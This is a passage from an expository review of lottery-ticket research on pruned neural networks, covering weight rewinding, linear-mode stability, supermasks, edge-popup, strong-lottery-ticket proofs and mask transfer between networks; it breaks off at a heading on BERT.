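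Unlike Frankle and Carbin, Gale and colleagues pruned gradually during a single training run, with no resets, and let deleted weights return. Different masks might have done better, but Gale and colleagues thought the size of the networks and the difficulty of the tasks were more likely to explain the failure. Later tests mostly support this explanation.

### Rewinding

The remedy was rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values at a slightly later step k instead of at step 0. The subnetwork then starts from m ⊙ θₖ rather than m ⊙ θ₀, where θₖ is the list of weights after k steps of ordinary training.

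In the earlier example, a layer's four weights start at 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and pruning keeps the first and last. If those two have moved to 0.3 and −0.5 by step k, the rewound subnetwork starts from these values instead of 0.1 and −0.4. All four weights were present while the two moved, so the deleted weights have influenced where the remaining two start. The mask still comes from the end of training, so nobody can identify the subnetwork at step k without first training past it.

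*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) introduced rewinding. On ImageNet, subnetworks matched the full networks when rewound to a point between 3% and 7% of the way through training, but not when reset to step 0. The same team introduced the stability test described below later that year.

| Network | Weights removed | Rewinding point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 70% | Epoch 4 of 90 |
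| Inception-v3 | 70% | Epoch 6 of 171 |
| Squeezenet | 50% | Epoch 10 of 150 |

Squeezenet, which its designers had already made small, could not learn at all if the weights went back too far.

A rewound subnetwork doesn't start from random initial weights, so Frankle and colleagues stopped calling it a winning ticket. They use the term "matching subnetwork" for one that reaches the full network's accuracy when trained from whatever step it starts at.

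### The stability test

Why should a few hundred steps make such a difference? Frankle and colleagues looked for an answer in the randomness of training. SGD processes the images in random order and often crops or flips them at random, so two runs from identical weights drift apart. Their test measures whether this drift matters:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both to the end, each with its own random order and its own cropping and flipping.
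4. Blend the two sets of final weights in varying proportions and measure the error of each blend.

If the final weights are W₁ and W₂, each blend is αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α running from 0 to 1 in 30 even steps, so the blends lie on a straight line between the two networks. The instability is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends. Suppose the copies have errors of 8% and 9%. The instability is 31.5 points if the worst blend has an error of 40%, and half a point if it has an error of 9%. Frankle and colleagues count anything under 2 points as stable. They call two networks linearly mode connected if the error does not rise significantly between them.

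Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one, for example when neurons have swapped roles between them. A network with two ReLU neurons might have to compute p − q from two positive inputs p and q. In one copy, neuron 1 passes on p with an output weight of 1, and neuron 2 passes on q with an output weight of −1. In the other copy, the neurons have traded places. Both copies compute p − q exactly. Averaging their weights makes each neuron take in half of p and half of q and sets both output weights to zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

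Only LeNet passed the test from step 0. For the other full networks, some blends did no better than random guessing. Every network became stable later in training, and the pruned networks usually did so before the full ones. The table gives the earliest point in training at which the copies could split and still give a stable result.

| Network | Full network | After pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
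| Lenet | Step 0 | Step 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Step 2,000 (3%) | Step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 | Step 1,000 (1.6%) | Step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | Epoch 18 (20%) | Epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | Epoch 28 (16%) | Epoch 6 (3.5%) |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart. To check whether this was the whole explanation, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split, no matter when it occurred, and the instability hardly changed.

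### Stability and successful pruning

The subnetworks in the right-hand column began to match the full network's accuracy at almost the same rewinding points where they became stable. When rewound to earlier points, they were less accurate. ResNet-20's subnetwork, reset to step 0 at the usual learning rate, was about 3 points less accurate than the full network and no better than a random mask of the same size. ResNet-50's was 2.4 points less accurate than its full network.

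The pattern also helps explain why warmup and low learning rates worked. Frankle and Carbin had chosen those settings only because they produced tickets. When Frankle and colleagues ran the stability test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with similar settings, the subnetworks were stable from step 0. Because nobody had chosen the settings for stability, this is fairly strong evidence that stability and tickets are connected.

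It isn't evidence that stability causes the accuracy, however, and the connection has gaps. Random masks on Lenet gave subnetworks that were close to stable but still less accurate than the full network, so stability is not enough. The timing also matches only over part of the range of densities. Frankle and colleagues mapped that range for two networks:

| | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
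| Random masks are good enough | Above 80% | Above 16.8% |
| Only magnitude pruning finds matching subnetworks | 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% |
| Stability and full accuracy arrive together | 51.2% to 13.4% | 6.9% to 1.5% |
| Nothing matches | Below 13.4% | Below 1.2% |

The top row shows why density matters to any claim about tickets. A random quarter of VGG-16's weights would also work, so finding a ticket of that size is less impressive than it sounds.

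Stable copies still end up with different weights. The distance between two trained copies of a stable ResNet-20 subnetwork was about a quarter of the distance each had moved during training, and for VGG-16 it was 45%. Their answers did become similar, however: two trained copies of ResNet-20's subnetwork disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images when training started from step 0, and on about 350 after rewinding far enough. Part of that drop comes from higher accuracy, since networks with fewer errors have less to disagree about. But disagreements also fell as a share of the maximum possible for the copies' accuracy, from half to about a fifth.

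If role-swapping is a common cause of bad blends, then stability would mean that the early steps determine which neuron takes which role. That would fit the results, but Frankle and colleagues compared weights and outputs and did not examine what individual neurons respond to.

### The revised hypothesis

For larger networks, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the original hypothesis. If training lasts T steps, there is a step k, much smaller than T, and a mask m that keeps few of the weights, such that a subnetwork started from m ⊙ θₖ reaches the full network's accuracy in the remaining T − k steps. When k is zero, this is the original hypothesis without its requirement about early stopping.

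How much weaker the claim is depends on what the network has learned by step k, and the full network has done a good part of the learning before the subnetwork starts training on its own. By step 500, ResNet-20 has moved only a short way from its starting weights toward its final ones, but its error has already fallen to about 30%, compared with 90% for guessing and 8.3% for the finished network. ResNet-50 at epoch 5 has an error of about 55% on a task with a thousand categories. These figures are for the full network, and deleting most of the weights at that point would presumably raise them.

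This changes the first step in the argument from tickets to neurons, which was that a small subset of the weights can learn what the whole network learns. A subset can do this from the start in Lenet, but the ResNet-50 experiments show only that a subset can finish the training after all the weights have trained together for the early steps. A small subset could still hold the knowledge after those steps, or the early steps could leave something in those weights that they would never have learned if trained alone.

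The revision also weakens the conjecture that SGD finds and trains a subnetwork whose initial random weights happened to suit training. Pruning failed to find such subnetworks in the larger networks at their usual settings. The subnetworks it produced there trained no better from their original weights than from new random ones. A better search method might still find them, but so far a subnetwork's advantage seems to come from early training at least as much as from its initial weights.

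### What the early steps supply

Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, investigated what the network learns in this short period. They changed only the images available before step k, so any difference in the final subnetworks had to come from the early steps. They trained a separate residual network on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, the hundred-category CIFAR-100 and a larger collection called CINIC-10. With all the data, the early period had to last 400 steps for CIFAR-10 and 800 for the other two. On CIFAR-10, 400 steps use 51,200 images, or about one pass through the training set.

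For CIFAR-100, a random 4% of the images, about 2,000, prepared the network as well as the whole set did over the same 400 steps. The network went through those images about 25 times. For CINIC-10, the subset was 28% of the images.

The choice of images mattered more than their number. Paul and colleagues ranked images by difficulty, using the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the right answer, averaged over ten networks. Suppose there are three categories and the first is correct. Predictions of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a distance of about 0.24, so the image counts as easy. Predictions of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 give about 1.07, which is hard. Training on only the easiest images prepared the network in half the usual number of steps. The hardest images, on CIFAR-10, were hardly better than skipping the early period. (This is no shortcut in practice, since the ranking requires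 training ten networks first.)

They also assigned random labels to half of the images during the early steps. The network was then no better prepared than at step 0, although it had trained for just as long. Training on only the easy images still worked, because wrongly labelled images tend to count as hard and get left out. So the early steps do more than bring the weights to a better size. They seem to teach the network something fairly simple about the task, since a small number of easy images is enough.

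Correct labels aren't strictly necessary, though. Paul and colleagues cite earlier work by Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, who replaced the early period with self-supervised training, in which the network learns from the images alone. This worked but took much longer. The early steps therefore probably supply something closer to general visual features than to facts about which picture belongs in which category.

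Paul and colleagues applied the stability test to the full network, one training image at a time, and found that subnetworks ended up more accurate when the average rise in loss between copies was smaller. This rise predicted how well the subnetworks would do better than the full network's accuracy at step k did. A network could therefore be a good starting point before it was especially good at the task. It also didn't have to be completely stable, because good rewinding points came before the full network passed the test.

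Warmup and rewinding both produce tickets where there were none, but an experiment on unpruned networks suggests that they work differently. The experiment used warmup to make training at a very high learning rate possible. Easy images were the worst choice for this warmup, while random or hard ones worked well if there were enough of them. Paul and colleagues suggest that the difference from rewinding arises because warmup takes up a much larger share of training.

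### Tickets in Bayesian networks

In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) went back to step 0 and looked for tickets in networks where each weight is a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single number. Such a network draws its weights from these curves each time it runs, and the variation in its answers indicates how uncertain they are. The researchers trained Bayesian and ordinary versions of a ResNet, a VGG and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images. The transformer combines parts of a picture by learned attention instead of convolution. Twenty rounds of pruning left about 1.2% of the weights.

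A weight represented by a bell curve has no single obvious measure of size. Pruning by |μ| alone worked well, as did pruning by |μ|/σ, which removes weights that are both close to zero and uncertain. Pruning by √(μ² + σ²) worked badly on the transformer. With the first two rules, the subnetworks matched their full networks in almost all cases until only about 10% of the weights remained. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds in Bayesian networks.

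In their control experiments, the ResNet and the VGG came close to the ticket's accuracy with redrawn starting weights, and also with masks that shuffled the positions of the kept weights within each layer. Both controls preserve how many weights each layer keeps. When the shuffling changed those numbers, the advantage disappeared. This suggests that a ticket's accuracy in these two networks depended mostly on the share of weights kept in each layer. Only the transformer clearly needed its particular mask together with its particular starting weights, although Frankle and Carbin's account would predict this for all three networks.

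The training used Adam at a low learning rate of 0.001, so the results don't show that tickets exist at step 0 under the SGD settings where earlier searches failed. The error bars come from running the same trained network repeatedly, so they leave out the variation between training runs. Kuhn and colleagues also did not analyze single neurons, because they judged that this kind of pruning made such analysis uninformative, so their results show which layers a ticket draws on but not how it spreads over neurons.

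They tried tickets from ordinary networks in Bayesian ones. They copied the mask and surviving weights into the means, left the spreads at their starting values and trained once more. This performed nearly as well as full Bayesian tickets for the ResNet and the VGG and cut computing time by up to half, but it fell short on the transformer.

Another comparison tested whether resetting the weights is useful. In learning rate rewinding, the surviving weights keep their trained values after each round, and only the learning rate schedule restarts. This beat resetting to step 0 at every density in all three ordinary networks, though the gains were less consistent in the Bayesian ones. This is a reason not to reset the weights if the goal is a small, accurate network. It doesn't support the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the surviving weights keep what they learned as part of the larger network.

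### The largest runs

Repeated pruning takes a lot of computation, and most of the evidence on large networks comes from pruning them in one step instead. Frankle and colleagues did this with their ImageNet networks. They ran the full cycle (train, prune 20% of the remaining weights, rewind, repeat) only on their smaller networks. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* ran the full cycle on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, the most demanding image task on which any of these studies did so. Pruning 20% per round takes five or six rounds to reach a density near 30%, and each round includes a training run on more than a million photographs.

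ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, not many more than VGG-19, so this run differed mostly in its data. Kuhn and colleagues repeated their experiment on a larger network, ViT-base, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights in its standard form, and found much the same pattern as in the smaller transformer. But they trained it only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 small pictures. Researchers have also searched for tickets in language models such as BERT, usually starting the subnetwork from the weights the model had after its general training on text.

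## What a mask carries without trained weights

In every experiment so far, researchers trained the surviving weights after pruning. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) skipped that step in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. They took the mask from a trained LeNet, applied it to the network's original random weights and tested the result on handwritten digits. The masked network got nearly 40% of the digits right, compared with about 10% for an untrained network without a mask, which is no better than guessing.

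Zhou and colleagues call a mask that does this a supermask. Only a list of zeros and ones passes from the trained network to the untrained one, so that list must carry some information about digits.

### Why deleting weights can act like training

Part of their explanation is that zero is a particularly good value for the pruned weights. When Zhou and colleagues froze these weights at their random starting values instead, the tickets trained less well, except perhaps when very few weights were left. They suspected that most of the pruned weights had already been moving toward zero during training. In the four-weight example used earlier, the pruned weights go from −0.3 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.05, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction.

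To test the idea, they set pruned weights that had shrunk during training to zero and returned those that had grown to their starting values. These networks matched ordinary tickets under light pruning and beat them under heavy pruning. The opposite rule, which zeroed the weights that had grown, did worse than zeroing pruned weights at random. Results improved again when they applied the first rule to the kept weights too, so that any that had shrunk also started from zero.

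Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is a form of training, because it moves many weights in the direction gradient descent would have moved them. This also explains why the pruning rule can vary somewhat. Keeping the weights that grew most worked as well as keeping the largest ones, and slightly better in Conv-2 and Conv-4. Both rules tend to delete weights that training shrinks.

If masking is training, a better mask should improve the network more. Keeping only the weights that were large after training and still had their original sign raised the untrained LeNet's accuracy to about 80%. Zhou and colleagues then fitted masks directly. They froze each weight at its random value and gave it a probability of being kept. At every step, they drew a mask using these probabilities, which gradient descent then adjusted. In some runs they also scaled up the remaining weights to make up for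 the missing ones, doubling them when half were gone.

| Network | Simple rule | Fitted mask | Fitted mask with scaling | Ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenet, digits | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

These are the best results over a range of mask sizes. On digits, choosing a mask worked as well as training the weights, and on photographs it came within 2 to 4 points.

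### Edge-popup

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, thought that drawing masks at random held this method back, since the program would hardly ever see the same subnetwork twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and always uses the weights with the highest scores:

1. Draw random weights and freeze them. Give each weight a positive score.
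2. In each layer, keep the k% of weights with the highest scores, treat the others as zero and run a batch of images.
3. For each neuron, compute how the loss would change if the neuron's total rose slightly.
4. Raise the score of every weight whose contribution would have pushed that total in a helpful direction, and lower the score of every weight that would have pushed it the wrong way. Include the weights that are currently switched off.
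5. Go back to step 2 with the next batch.

If a weight w connects neuron u to neuron v, its score s becomes

s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z

where I is the total at v, Z is the activity of u and α is the step size. Suppose ∂L/∂I is −0.5, so the loss would fall if the total rose, and α is 0.1. A switched-off weight of 0.4 from a neuron with activity 2 would add 0.8 to the total, so its score rises by 0.04. A kept weight of −0.3 from a neuron with activity 1 subtracts 0.3, so its score drops by 0.015. If their scores were 0.50 and 0.52, they are now 0.54 and 0.505, and the two weights trade places.

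The rule is an approximation. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true gradient of the loss with respect to that score is zero almost everywhere. Edge-popup instead adjusts the scores as if they fed directly into the total. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that when one weight replaces another in this way, the loss on the current batch falls, provided the loss is smooth enough and the change is small.

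The masks worked best when they kept 30–70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights stay. Winning tickets can be much sparser because their weights are still trained, whereas a supermask can improve the network only by choosing which weights to keep. Wider networks also did better, even with the same number of kept weights, presumably because they offer more masks to choose from. A subnetwork with half the weights of a sufficiently wide, random Conv-6 did as well as the whole network did after training.

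The best-known result on ImageNet is that a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights contains a subnetwork that matches a trained ResNet-34 at 73.3% accuracy, with slightly fewer weights (20.6 million against 21.8 million). This required giving all the weights in a layer the same magnitude and randomly choosing only their signs. With ordinary random weights, the subnetwork reached 67.95%. The full Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% when trained, so even the better subnetwork was less accurate than the trained version of the network it came from.

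Edge-popup can also fall short on simple problems. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025), which searches for supermasks by a process modelled on evolution, also ran edge-popup on small artificial datasets. Edge-popup's average accuracy was noticeably lower than that of ordinary training in every case.

### Vision transformers in 2026

*Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, March 2026) replaced the scores with gates. Each gate multiplies its weight by an adjustable setting μ plus random noise, with the sum limited to between 0 and 1. Because a gate can open partway, gradient descent can adjust μ directly. A penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes the network to use fewer weights. Every gate starts at μ = 0.5, where it has an 84% chance of being open, compared with 16% at μ = −0.5.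 After training, the method removes the noise and keeps only the weights with a positive μ.

The method found much sparser masks than edge-popup. In a Wide ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, both reached 88% accuracy, but the gates removed 90.5% of the weights while edge-popup removed 50%. Accuracy was still well below that of trained networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 83.1% with gates, while the ResNet-50 tickets that Liu and colleagues trained on the same images reached almost 92%.

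Tsayag and Lindenbaum also tried two vision transformers on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Weights removed | Masked, never trained | Trained comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-T | 50% | 80% | 87.26%, full network |
| ViT-base | 90% | 76% | 85.09%, after pruning 30% of the weights |

The paper says that the masks retain 87–92% of the full models' performance. The 92% is right for Swin-T, but the paper gives no accuracy for a full, trained ViT-base. The 87% seems to come from dividing ViT-base's 76% by Swin-T's 87.26%, which compares two different designs.

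They also describe these as the first such results for transformers. That may hold for vision transformers, but in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) cite two earlier studies that found untrained subnetworks in other transformers, and had themselves run edge-popup on versions of the language model GPT-2.

### A subnetwork for every target

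Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that any random network, if large enough, contains an untrained subnetwork as accurate as a trained network. This is now known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. Their informal argument is that a given subnetwork has some tiny chance q of being good enough, so the chance that all S subnetworks fail is about (1 − q)^S, which becomes negligible because S grows so fast with width. (Subnetworks share weights, so their chances aren't really independent.)

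*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* turned this into a theorem, which covers any target network with ReLU neurons, l layers and weights below a certain size. With high probability, a random network with 2l layers and enough neurons per layer contains a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's on every input of bounded size. The required width is polynomial in the size of the target and in 1/ε.

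The proof copies the target network one weight at a time. A target weight w turns an input x into wx. In the random network, x can reach the same output through a hidden neuron, and the strength of that route is the product of two random weights. With enough hidden neurons, one route will have nearly the right strength, and the mask deletes the others. A ReLU neuron passes on only positive totals, so each target weight needs one route for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Each target layer therefore takes up two layers of the random network.

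This is wasteful because it discards nearly every route. Matching a target weight to within 0.01 with a single random number between −1 and 1 takes on the order of 100 candidates. In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) keep several routes and add their strengths. The task is then to choose, from a handful of random numbers, the subset whose sum is closest to the target.

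The five random numbers 0.62, −0.48, 0.81, −0.27 and 0.15 have 32 subsets. The single number nearest to a target of 0.3 is 0.15, but 0.62 − 0.48 + 0.15 = 0.29. Other subsets have sums close to other targets.

| Target | 0.62 | −0.48 | 0.81 | −0.27 | 0.15 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
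| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.12 |

Each extra number doubles the number of subsets, so the number of random numbers needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Getting within 0.001 of a target takes about 1,000 random numbers if one can pick only a single number, but a constant multiple of about 10 if one can add several together. The mathematician George Lueker proved this in 1998, and showed that the same set of random numbers can approximate every target between −0.5 and 0.5.

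For a target of width d with l layers, Pensia and colleagues need a random network of width proportional to

d · log(dl / min(ε, δ))

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. They put the width required by the earlier proof at roughly d⁵l²/ε². If the target doubles in width, the earlier bound grows 32-fold, while theirs slightly more than doubles. Their theorem also covers all targets of a given shape at once. With high probability, one random network contains a close copy of every one of them.

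They tested the method on a trained digit classifier with 397,000 weights and 97.19% accuracy. The method needed 3,725,871 random numbers, a little over nine per weight, and finding the sums took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The copy was exactly as accurate as the original, but making it required a trained network to copy. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* also shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every possible dataset, so knowing that a good subnetwork exists does not guarantee an efficient way to find it.

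The theorems concern subnetworks of a random network that is wider and deeper than the target. They don't imply that an untrained network contains a subnetwork as good as the full network could become through training. This is consistent with the ImageNet results, where a large random network, once masked, matched a smaller trained one.

### The same proof for attention

Attention, the part of a transformer that relates different positions in a text or picture, needed its own argument. It multiplies the input at each position by two weight matrices to produce a "query" and a "key", then compares queries with keys. A mask can't turn one random matrix into an arbitrary target matrix, because it can only keep each entry or set it to zero. Otsuka and colleagues noticed that the query and key matrices always appear multiplied together, so the random network can use two matrices to approximate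 a single target matrix, W_Q W_Kᵀ. The subset-sum method then applies without any extra layers. A similar step handles the other two matrices in attention.

If the input has d dimensions and the model has H parallel attention heads, the random queries and keys need a number of dimensions proportional to d · log(Hd^(3/2)) for a fixed error. Otsuka and colleagues extend this to complete transformers, but without the normalization layers used in practice. In a test on artificial data, the error shrank with the number of dimensions n roughly as 0.8 · e^(−0.06n), which gives 0.04 for n = 50 and 0.002 for n = 100.

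The proof uses larger random weights for queries and keys than is normal. When Otsuka and colleagues scaled up these weights in GPT-2 by the corresponding factor, about 2.8, edge-popup found better subnetworks, with loss closer to that of trained models.

### The information is in the choice

These theorems undercut any argument that a network had stored the knowledge for a task because it contains a subnetwork that does the task. Before anyone has chosen a task, a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork that recognizes cats and another that classifies every cat as a dog. The five numbers in the example don't store 0.3 in any useful sense, since they yield 0.5 and −0.1 just as easily, and whoever picks the subset must already know the target.

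Pensia and colleagues used a counting argument to find a lower bound on the number of random weights a network needs. A network with N weights has at most 2^N masks. Approximating every d × d matrix (within a size limit) to a precision of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^(d²) different networks, so N must be at least about d² · log₂(1/ε). For a 100 × 100 matrix and a precision of 0.01, that is about 66,000 weights, ignoring constants. The bound holds however the random weights are drawn, because the mask has to specify the target matrix and carries at most one bit per weight.

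A mask can still hold a lot of information. Recording which 30% of the 69 million weights in a Wide ResNet-50 are kept takes about 0.88 bits per weight, or about 7.6 megabytes in all. The random weights take up almost no space, because a computer can regenerate them from a single seed number. Zhou and colleagues suggest storing networks this way, as a seed and a mask. The seed has nothing to do with images, so everything such a network has learned about them must be in the mask, even though the mask is useless with a different seed.

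The proofs support Wentworth's point that masking creates much of the ability it seems to uncover, at least for untrained networks. They also weaken the third step of the argument from tickets to neurons, that many different subsets of the weights can perform the same task. In a wide enough network this is true of every task, including those the network was never trained on, so it can't by itself show how a trained network stores knowledge. A mask fitted to a trained network is more informative if it works better than a mask of the same size fitted to a random network.

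The conclusion is different for whole neurons, at least in networks with one hidden layer. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* shows that to imitate even one ReLU neuron by choosing among intact random neurons, either the number of neurons or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. So a small set of intact neurons that can do a task is better evidence about what those neurons compute than a scattered set of weights would be. This may not hold for other architectures. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) shows that random convolutional networks can contain structured tickets, in which weights are kept or removed in whole blocks.

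The theorems also leave open whether neurons carry single features. In Pensia and colleagues' construction, every second layer of the masked network has one neuron for each neuron in the target, with nearly the same activity. Masking can therefore produce a network that represents cats with one neuron or with ten, depending on how the target represents them.

### What a winning ticket's mask encodes

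A winning ticket's mask has to do less than a supermask, since the weights will still train. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examines what information such a mask conveys to a network rewound to an early training step. Its team overlaps with the one behind the experiments on easy images.

Paul and colleagues give a geometric answer. In a network with just two weights, every possible setting is a point on a map, and the settings with low error might form a valley. A mask that deletes the second weight confines the network to the line where that weight is zero, so training can succeed only if the line crosses the valley. A real network has millions of weights, but a mask still confines it to a flat slice of the space of settings. They propose that a useful mask marks a slice that crosses the low-error region found in the previous round.

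They tested this on three residual networks by checking whether the error rose along a straight line between the trained networks from successive rounds of pruning. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the error stayed low along the line when the weights went back to step 2,000, and the pruned networks matched the full one. When the weights went back to step 0 or step 250, the error rose along the line and the pruned networks no longer matched the full one. ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same pattern, with success at step 5,000 and failure at step 1,250. In early rounds, the trained network was still inside the low-error region immediately after pruning. In later rounds, pruning pushed it out and retraining brought it back, until eventually the slice seemed to miss the region altogether.

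This also helps explain why pruning works better in small steps. The error rises steeply in some directions, so deleting many weights at once can leave the network unable to reach the low-error region. Retraining between steps produces more small weights that are safe to delete.

On this account, a ticket's mask records which weights can be zero *together* while the network can still reach a good solution. It doesn't rank neurons by importance, and a weight's place in the mask means little without the rest of the mask and the starting point of training. Bebchuk and Shavit likewise conclude from their toy networks that a ticket consists of both a mask and its initial values.

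### How much of the starting point is in the signs

Zhou and colleagues also tested which property of a ticket's starting values makes them better than new random ones. They drew new values from the original distribution, shuffled the ticket's own starting values within each layer, or set every weight in a layer to the same size with a random sign. None of these versions trained as well as the original ticket, but all three improved when each weight kept its original sign. Giving every weight in a layer the same size made no significant difference to accuracy if the original signs were kept.

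In the four-weight example, the ticket starts at 0.1 and −0.4. By this account, 0.25 and −0.25 would work just as well because they have the same signs, while −0.1 and 0.4 would work poorly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has trouble moving a weight through zero. If so, the ticket's starting point holds little more than one bit for each kept weight, which is its sign.

The signs may not be quite so decisive. In Frankle and Carbin's noise experiment, tickets still beat redrawn networks when the noise was strong enough to flip about two-fifths of the signs. Also, Zhou and colleagues used only Lenet and the small convolutional networks, where tickets exist at step 0 anyway.

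Frankle and colleagues noted that copying the signs to a fresh random start did not work in larger networks. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) addresses this problem and cites work by Gadhikar and Burkholz, who found that repeated pruning can fail because resetting the weights discards signs learned during training, which the smaller network then struggles to relearn. This fits the success of learning rate rewinding, which keeps the trained values and their signs. *Find A Winning Sign* proposes a slight variant of that method and claims in its subtitle that the sign "is all we need to win the lottery". Even if the claim is right, the larger network would have learned these signs during training, which is further from the idea of a lucky random start.

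### Moving a mask to another network

Neuron order may also explain why a mask fails with new random weights. As in the earlier p − q example, two training runs could learn much the same thing with their neurons in a different order. A mask made for one order would then delete the wrong weights in the other.

Suppose a layer has four inputs and two neurons. In network A, neuron 1 uses inputs 1 and 2, and neuron 2 uses inputs 3 and 4. Network B starts from different random weights and learns the reverse, so neuron 1 uses inputs 3 and 4, and neuron 2 uses inputs 1 and 2.

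| | A's mask | A's mask, reordered for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 |

A's mask would cut every connection that B's neurons need. With its rows swapped, it fits.

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested this on real networks:

1. Train two full networks, A and B, from different random weights.
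2. Find a mask for A by iterative magnitude pruning.
3. Pair each neuron in A with one in B so that their activities on the training images are as similar as possible.
4. Reorder A's mask to follow this pairing.
5. Apply it to B's weights from an early training step and train the subnetwork.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the reordered mask always beat the original on B at densities from 20% down to 3%, and its advantage grew as the networks became sparser. The result also held on CIFAR-100, and the paper reports gains for a VGG network and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Wider networks gave better results, apparently because a good partner for each neuron was easier to find. In a widened ResNet-20, the new subnetwork ended up in the same low-error region as A's own ticket, after allowing for the different order of the neurons.

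Starting from later steps helped the reordered mask up to a point. At high sparsity it didn't help the original mask, so a few epochs of training in B can't make up for having the neurons in the wrong order. But neither the reordered mask nor A's own ticket did well when training started from step 0. The method also requires training both full networks first, so it saves no computation.

A neuron's position is arbitrary, since A's neuron 1 may correspond to B's neuron 200, but its role seems much less so. If each run divided the work among its neurons completely differently, no one-to-one pairing would make A's mask fit B. The improvement suggests that at least some neurons in B do much the same job as their counterparts in A and need many of the same connections.

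That is indirect evidence against the view that knowledge sits in arbitrary groups of neurons. The pairing is approximate, and the reordered mask only comes closer to the original ticket's performance. A shared role also doesn't have to be simple, because two networks could each learn a neuron that responds to both cats and car doors. Adnan and colleagues matched neurons by their activity and didn't examine what they responded to.

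## How many different tickets one network holds

Grosse and Backes got a different ticket from each training run, so a network seems to hold more than one. To measure how much two tickets differ, researchers often use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights both masks keep, divided by the number at least one of them keeps. Some overlap arises by chance. If two random masks each keep a share p of the weights, their expected overlap is

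p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

This is 0.33 at a density of 50%, 0.18 at 30% and 0.005 at 1%, so an overlap means little without the density.

Researchers also test whether tickets transfer between tasks. They find a ticket on one task, train it on a second task and compare it with a ticket found on that second task.

### Image tickets on other images

Morcos, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *One ticket to win them all*, moved tickets between six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, Places365 (photographs of scenes), SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes). They pruned a VGG-19 and a ResNet-50 for up to 30 rounds, leaving as little as about 0.1% of the weights, and ran each experiment with six random seeds.

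Tickets found on the two largest datasets, ImageNet and Places365, came close to the accuracy of tickets found on the target dataset itself. Tickets from small datasets transferred less well. The number of categories also mattered. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, but tickets from CIFAR-100, which has more categories, transferred better to other datasets, even to the easy pictures of clothes. VGG-19 tickets found with either SGD or Adam also mostly worked with the other optimizer, although lightly pruned tickets found with SGD did worse than random tickets when trained with Adam.

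So a ticket can also work on images other than the ones used to find it. This could mean that one set of weights wins on every task, or that several different sets can win on the same task. Morcos and colleagues compared accuracies rather than masks, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

Some of the benefit of a transferred ticket may not depend on which particular weights it keeps. The random tickets used for comparison had new weights and a mask shuffled across the whole network, so they did not preserve the proportion of weights that pruning had kept in each layer. In a separate check on CIFAR-10, shuffling the mask within each layer did moderate harm, while shuffling it across layers did far more. A transferred ticket might therefore beat a random one largely because it keeps a sensible number of weights in each layer. The transferred tickets also started from rewound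 weights, so an ImageNet ticket had already been trained on ImageNet for three epochs, and part of the advantage of large datasets could be ordinary pretraining.

### Nearly identical masks in BERT

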